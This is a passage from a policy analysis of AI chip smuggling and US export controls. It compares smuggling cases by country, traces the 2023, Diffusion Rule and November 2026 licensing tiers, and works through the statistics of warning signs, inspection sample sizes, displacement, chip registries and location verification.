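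Chance and publicity also affect how much scrutiny a company receives. Journalists examined Megaspeed much more closely in November 2026, after reports of an affair between Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive, and Huang's resignation from Nvidia. Two of the disclosures described above, about its contracts and the Shanghai data centre, followed within three weeks. A company with the same import figures but no scandal might have attracted far less attention.

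Cases are also old by the time they become public. EarthMade's alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024, but prosecutors didn't charge its owner until September 2026. Most investigations take years, according to the lawyer Gerut quotes. The cases are therefore better evidence of where smugglers went from 2023 to 2025 than of where they go now, especially if smugglers have moved away from countries that tightened their controls.

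### Counting cases per unit of trade

Countries that import more tend to have more cases, even if smuggling is no more common there. Dividing the number of cases by the amount of legitimate trade is one way to correct for this. Comparable figures for AI chip imports don't exist, so the table uses data-centre capacity as a rough substitute. The last column gives the range of rates consistent with so few cases, assuming cases occur independently and at random.

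| Country | Cases | Capacity (MW) | Cases per 1,000 MW | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 2 | 134 | 14.9 | 1.8–54 |
| Malaysia | 5 | 930 | 5.4 | 1.7–12.5 |
| Singapore | 3 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.6–8.8 |
| India | 1 | 1,300 | 0.8 | 0.02–4.3 |

The capacities come from earlier sections, and Malaysia's is the midpoint of AMRO's range. The Thai figure covers only Bangkok, so Thailand's true rate is lower than the one in the table.

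The correction moves Thailand from third place to first, but the ranges overlap so much that the order is unreliable. The cases are also not fully independent, since prosecutors have linked Supermicro and Megaspeed. Each case counts as one, whether it involves $13 million or $2.5 billion. Weighting cases by value would help an agency that wants to know where most chips are lost, but the result would depend almost entirely on Supermicro and Megaspeed.

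The OECD and the European Union's intellectual property office have used a more developed version of this correction to study trade in fake goods. They compare an economy's share of customs seizures with its share of ordinary trade. An economy that accounts for 10 per cent of seizures but only 2 per cent of imports sends out more fakes than its share of trade would suggest. In 2017 they also looked at whether each economy makes the goods being faked. One that sends out many fakes but makes few of those goods itself is probably a transit point.

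The second step suits AI chips well, because almost no third country makes them. Taiwan is the main exception, and Malaysia's server factories are a partial one. But the OECD worked from many thousands of seizures by customs services in many countries, while the public record on AI chips consists of about a dozen cases, most of them American. Dividing by trade also doesn't correct for differences in how hard officials look. For that, a rater would need the number of inspections in each country as well as the number of violations found. BIS could calculate violations per inspection from its own end-use checks, and this rate would be more informative than a count of indictments if some of the checked shipments were chosen at random.

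## Using a country rating in licensing, inspections and sales checks

The United States has grouped countries for AI chip licences three times since 2023, and diversion risk explains only part of each grouping.

### Three sets of country rules

The controls of October 2022 targeted China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to most countries in its Country Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes), leaving out those also in its favoured groups, A:5 and A:6. It did so because, according to its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), Chinese operations were seeking chips through transshipment and diversion, and using them in data centres abroad. But BIS relied on these existing groups rather than drawing up a list of countries where this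 was likely. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and Vietnam therefore needed a licence, while those in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where most of the known smuggling cases arose, did not.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted the whole world into three tiers, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes in detail.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies and chip-making partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
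| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with extra room for small orders and approved companies |
| 3 | China, Iran, Russia and others under US arms embargoes | Presumption of denial |

CSIS infers that Washington wanted tier 1 partners whose reexport controls and enforcement matched its own, which would explain why Poland and the Baltic states were left out of tier 1. It also describes the Southeast Asian and Eastern European members of tier 2 as flagged diversion risks. Other countries seem to have been put in tier 2 for different reasons, such as India's history of non-alignment and Switzerland's neutrality. The rule also aimed to keep tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the most advanced AI, a goal that would make sense even without chip smuggling.

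The tier 2 cap's one advantage over a licence was that it limited the damage from undetected smuggling, because a country can't pass on more chips than it imports. But the cap of 50,000 H100s was tight for a country with a data-centre industry. In eight-chip servers, that many H100s draw at most 64 MW, about 6 per cent of Johor's operating data-centre capacity in mid-2026. BIS set the cap in units of processing performance, so the same allowance would have covered only about 22,000 B200s.

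The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and US allies, according to Morrison Foerster. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that the controls then returned to their December 2024 form, which was based on the three D groups.

The November 2026 rule kept those groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers in these five countries don't need a licence if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites diversion as its reason for adding all five, and four of them were on the 2023 list. Brazil is harder to explain, since Grunewald and Aird gave it two maybes and no known case involves it.

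The table shows what each rule meant for the ten countries on the 2023 list.

| Country | Licence needed from October 2023 | Diffusion Rule tier | Licence needed from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | 2 | No |
| Indonesia | No | 2 | Yes |
| Malaysia | No | 2 | Yes |
| Philippines | No | 2 | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| Singapore | No | 2 | Yes |
| Taiwan | No | 1 | No |
| Thailand | No | 2 | Yes |
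| United Arab Emirates | Yes | 2 | Probably not |
| Vietnam | Yes | 2 | Yes |

The last column assumes that Saudi Arabia and Vietnam are still in their 2023 groups. The UAE's promotion to A:5 in July 2026 should have ended its general licence requirement, unless BIS made an exception for AI chips. Vietnam's absence from the November five doesn't mean BIS considers it safe, because a licence requirement already applied there.

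### Why use countries at all?

A smuggler can register a new company in a few days, but can't easily move a data centre to another country. A country rule is also simple for sellers to apply, and it brings a sale to BIS's attention before the chips leave. CSIS describes the Diffusion Rule's caps as an admission that officials can't police every buyer. The caps were meant to reduce the number of spare chips that could end up in China.

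Country rules also put pressure on governments. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a Thai vice minister who promised closer scrutiny of data centres because Thailand doesn't want to be a transshipment hub. Malaysia planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). These responses may not reduce chip leaks, but a warning to a single company probably wouldn't have prompted them.

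The affected governments have a lot to lose. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and that analysts expect tighter scrutiny to slow the sector's growth. In early December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told two ministers to meet chip makers and assess the effects of US chip restrictions, which could affect tens of thousands of jobs (The Straits Times, *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026).

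The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Anwar had already told parliament Malaysia would accept a condition requiring American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but would not accept a similar condition for Chinese or other foreign investors. BIS's summary of the November rule contains no such condition, so he may have been describing wider trade talks. Singapore objected less directly, by defending its reputation as a business hub with a strong rule of law.

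*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS issued the rule without prior notice and comment, so governments had no formal chance to object beforehand. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

American companies objected more strongly to the Diffusion Rule. Nvidia protested in January 2025 that it would weaken American competitiveness. The cloud company Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have exceeded the 7 per cent limit on the share of its AI computing power that an American company could place in any one tier 2 country. CSIS warned that, in the longer term, tier 2 countries might build their own less advanced AI industry or turn to openly published Chinese models to avoid depending on Washington's goodwill. The rule didn't last long enough to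 test this forecast. CSIS also thought in 2025 that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, which would limit how far these countries could reduce their dependence on the United States.

The November rule's exemption for American companies answers some of the industry's complaint. It also makes the rule depend partly on who owns the buyer, instead of where the buyer is. An American cloud company in Johor can buy chips without a licence, while a Malaysian company next door needs one. This is reasonable if American owners are easier to hold to account. But prosecutors have also charged people who ran American companies with diverting chips, so a US headquarters doesn't guarantee that chips will stay with the buyer.

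### The EU's last resort

The European Union has a similar but narrower power. Since June 2023, Article 12f of its main regulation on trade sanctions against Russia has allowed the Council, which represents the member governments, to ban exports of particular goods to a third country that passes them on to Russia.

The power has separate tests for the goods and the country. The goods must already be on the EU's list of banned exports to Russia, must be sensitive or useful to Russia's military or industry, and must carry a high and continuing risk of reaching Russia through third countries. The Council must also find that the country has "systematically and persistently failed" to stop the trade despite earlier EU outreach and assistance. The EU starts with diplomacy, then takes measures against individual companies.

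The EU first used the power in 2026, against Kyrgyzstan, for computer-controlled machine tools and radios. By then the power was almost three years old, and Kyrgyzstan had been a well-known route for as long. Every member state must agree to a sanctions decision, so the power is slow to use, but the government concerned gets plenty of warning and knows what it has to fix. Like the unused 2007 BIS proposal, the EU test is based on a government's conduct. The five countries on the American list are there because of the risk in each country, so a government could improve its controls and still not know what would get its country removed.

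### Destination as one warning sign in eleven

The Bureau of Industry and Security's May 2025 guidance lists 11 red flags for AI chip sales, and the ninth is the buyer's country.

| Subject | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Buyer | No AI chip purchases before October 2022, or a sharp rise since; little presence online; a home address; an address shared with a party on a US restricted list; a law office or virtual office as the supposed user; an undisclosed headquarters or parent company |
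| Order | An unknown installation address; delivery to a business with no obvious need for many AI chips, such as a freight forwarder |
| Site | A data centre that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling and space; a cloud provider that can't confirm its users are not headquartered in China |
| Destination | A purchaser in a country that already requires a licence |

The destination sign followed the licence rules of the time, so in May 2025 it would not have flagged a buyer in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Most of the other signs apply wherever the customer is, and BIS states that several also cover domestic buyers, so they could flag a suspicious reseller in California.

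BIS also recommends checks on new customers, especially those outside Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. It advises sellers to check when the company was founded and who owns it, and to obtain a written statement that the data centre can run the servers. BIS considers a site visit or an independent audit best practice. Data centres of 10 MW or more deserve extra attention because they could train AI models for Chinese companies. A 10 MW site could power about 980 eight-chip H100 servers, or some 7,800 chips, if cooling needed no power.

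Many honest buyers will show at least one of these signs. For example, an AI start-up founded after October 2022 cannot have bought AI chips before then. A warning sign is a reason to ask the buyer questions, and unwillingness to answer may be another warning sign.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knows of a risky company that isn't on a public list, it can write to sellers directly, as *BIS Issues Guidance on Addressing Export Diversion Risks* (2024) explains. Such a warning doesn't harm other buyers in the same country, but it works only if BIS has identified the company and the right sellers get the letter.

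### An illustration: 19 honest chips for each diverted one

Suppose smugglers divert 5 per cent of the AI chips sent to a country. The rates in this example are invented. A seller that refuses all orders from the country would block 95 legitimate chips for every five diverted ones, or 19 for each. That would be worth doing only if a diverted chip did more than 19 times as much harm as a lost sale of a legitimate one. A licence requirement is less drastic because BIS can approve legitimate orders, but all 95 legitimate chips still have to wait for a decision.

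Now suppose the seller checks each order for one warning sign, such as a data centre that can't show it has enough power. The sign appears in 60 per cent of orders that end in diversion and in 6 per cent of honest ones. Of 1,000 equal-sized orders, 50 will end in diversion. The sign appears in 30 of those and in 57 of the 950 honest orders, so the chance that a flagged order ends in diversion is 30 out of 87, or 34 per cent. Refusing only flagged orders blocks 1.9 honest orders for each diverted one, though it lets 20 diverted orders through.

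The same warning sign can be applied in a country where smugglers divert only 0.5 per cent of chips:

| Chance that an order ends in diversion | Country with 5% diverted | Country with 0.5% diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Any order | 5% | 0.5% |
| Order with the warning sign | 34% | 4.8% |
| Order without it | 2.2% | 0.2% |

A flagged order from the safer country is more than twice as likely to be diverted as an unflagged order from the riskier one. A seller that looked closely only at orders from the riskier country would therefore check some lower-risk orders while missing higher-risk ones. The country still matters, because a flagged order has a 34 per cent chance of being diverted if it comes from the riskier country and under 5 per cent if it comes from the safer one.

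The calculation is a form of Bayes' rule. The odds of diversion start at 1 to 19, and the sign multiplies them by ten (60 divided by 6), giving 10 to 19. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise them to 100 to 19, or 84 per cent. But warning signs are rarely independent. A company founded last month will probably also have a thin website and no record of earlier purchases, and a seller who multiplies the odds for each of these will greatly overestimate the risk.

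Evidence can also lower the estimated chance of diversion. If 90 per cent of honest buyers would pass a site visit but only 20 per cent of diverters would, a pass cuts the chance that a buyer in the riskier country is a diverter from 5 to about 1.2 per cent. Honest buyers in a country rated as high-risk therefore benefit from site visits.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to know how many checks it takes to find diversion if it exists. Let *p* be the share of chips that smugglers have diverted. A chip picked at random is where it should be with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* chips picked at random are all in place with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a probability *c* of finding at least one missing chip, that product must equal 1 − *c*. Taking logarithms gives

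n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

If 10,000 chips in a million are missing, the missing share *p* is 0.01. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, the number of checks *n* is ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or about 230. Grunewald and Aird give 500 for this example, which is more than needed, since 500 checks would find at least one 99.3 per cent of the time.

| Share diverted | Checks for 90% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
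|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips diverted and hardly at all on the total number of chips. Making 230 checks is feasible for an agency that made about 1,000 end-use checks on all kinds of goods in 2021. But they would find between two and three missing chips on average, which is enough to show that some are missing but too few for a good estimate of how many.

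The formula also assumes that inspectors can pick any chip at random, which requires a list of chips and their owners. In practice they visit sites, and the chips at one site may well be all present or all gone. If so, checking ten chips at each of 23 equally large sites is no better than checking one at each, and the confidence falls from 90 to 21 per cent. Inspectors should therefore spread their checks over as many sites as they can.

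A country rating can make the checks more productive. Suppose 200,000 of the million chips are in highly rated countries and 8,000 of those are missing, while only 2,000 of the other 800,000 are missing. Inspectors would then have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip with 57 checks in the highly rated countries. If they made 180 checks there and 50 elsewhere, they would find about seven missing chips on average, three times as many as with 230 checks spread evenly over all the chips.

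The 50 checks elsewhere can reveal a wrong rating, but a budget officer would be tempted to cut them because they would find almost nothing if the rating were right. If the rating is wrong and all 10,000 missing chips are in countries with low ratings, the 50 checks would have a 47 per cent chance of finding at least one in the first year and an 85 per cent chance over three years. Without them the chance is zero, and inspectors would go on believing the rating. The checks must also be chosen at random. Ang reports that Indonesian officials found server racks without GPUs when they raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary in 2026, but they went there at the FBI's request, so the find is weak evidence of how common missing chips are in Indonesia.

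### Displacement

Smugglers can read licence rules and published ratings. If a licence requirement makes one country harder to use, some will give up and others will switch to another country. Suppose a new rule cuts diversion through Malaysia from 1,000 chips to 200, but half of the other 800 chips go through the Philippines instead. An analyst looking only at Malaysian data would conclude that the rule had stopped 800 chips, when it had stopped 400.

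US experience fits this pattern. After BIS extended its licence requirement to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam in 2023, the largest alleged schemes ran through Malaysia, Singapore and probably Thailand, where most buyers needed no licence. The rule may have pushed smugglers there, but those countries were also building data centres quickly and might have attracted them anyway. C4ADS also found shipments through Vietnam while the requirement was in force, so a licence rule doesn't close a route completely.

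Of the ten countries on the 2023 list, India, the Philippines, Taiwan and probably the UAE have no general licence requirement under the November 2026 rule. They are sensible places to look first for displaced trade. Smugglers could also stay where they are and change their method, for example by setting up buyers with an American parent company to use the exemption.

Anyone who maintains a rating should therefore date it and revise it at regular intervals and whenever a major control changes. Import figures and random checks in unlisted countries would show a shift sooner than prosecutions would. Governments have to publish licence rules so that sellers can follow them, but an inspection agency can keep its priorities secret and change them without notice.

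### Registries and location checks

Some measures track chips directly and don't need a country rating. Grunewald and Aird were confident that BIS should set up a chip registry. Exporters would report each sale of high-performance AI chips, and BIS would keep a central record of who owns them. Inspectors could then draw the random sample that the formula requires, and ask owners to show their chips or mail them in.

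CNAS proposed in 2025 that exporters and owners notify BIS of AI chip exports, reexports and changes of ownership, and argued that BIS could require this under its existing powers. Such a registry would depend on honest reports, and a smuggler's front company could truthfully register its purchase and then ship the chips to China. An inspector could still use the record to see which company should have them.

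Location verification would allow remote checks. In one version, a trusted server sends a coded challenge to a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,000 km away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that a chip in Johor isn't in Shenzhen. The method works less well near a border. A chip in Hanoi would have to reply to a local server within about a millisecond to show that it isn't in China, and ordinary network delays could make it fail the check even if it is in Hanoi.

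Chips that smugglers have taken offline would not respond to a location check. A missing response would be a reason for inspectors to visit, but broken and retired chips wouldn't respond either. A location check also can't show who is renting a chip, so it doesn't address remote access by Chinese companies.

Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 rule includes neither a general registry nor compulsory location verification. The reports that exporters must file to use the exemption for American companies amount to a small registry covering only some buyers in five countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification for exported AI chips. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built software for checking chips' locations, which was optional for customers.

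BIS could also introduce location checks through country licences. CNAS suggests that BIS allow chip imports on the condition that buyers regularly prove the chips are outside China. BIS can already set this condition through its ordinary licensing process. The November rule makes this easier in Malaysia and the other four countries, because most buyers there must now apply for a licence. For India or Taiwan, BIS would need a new rule or the sellers' voluntary cooperation.
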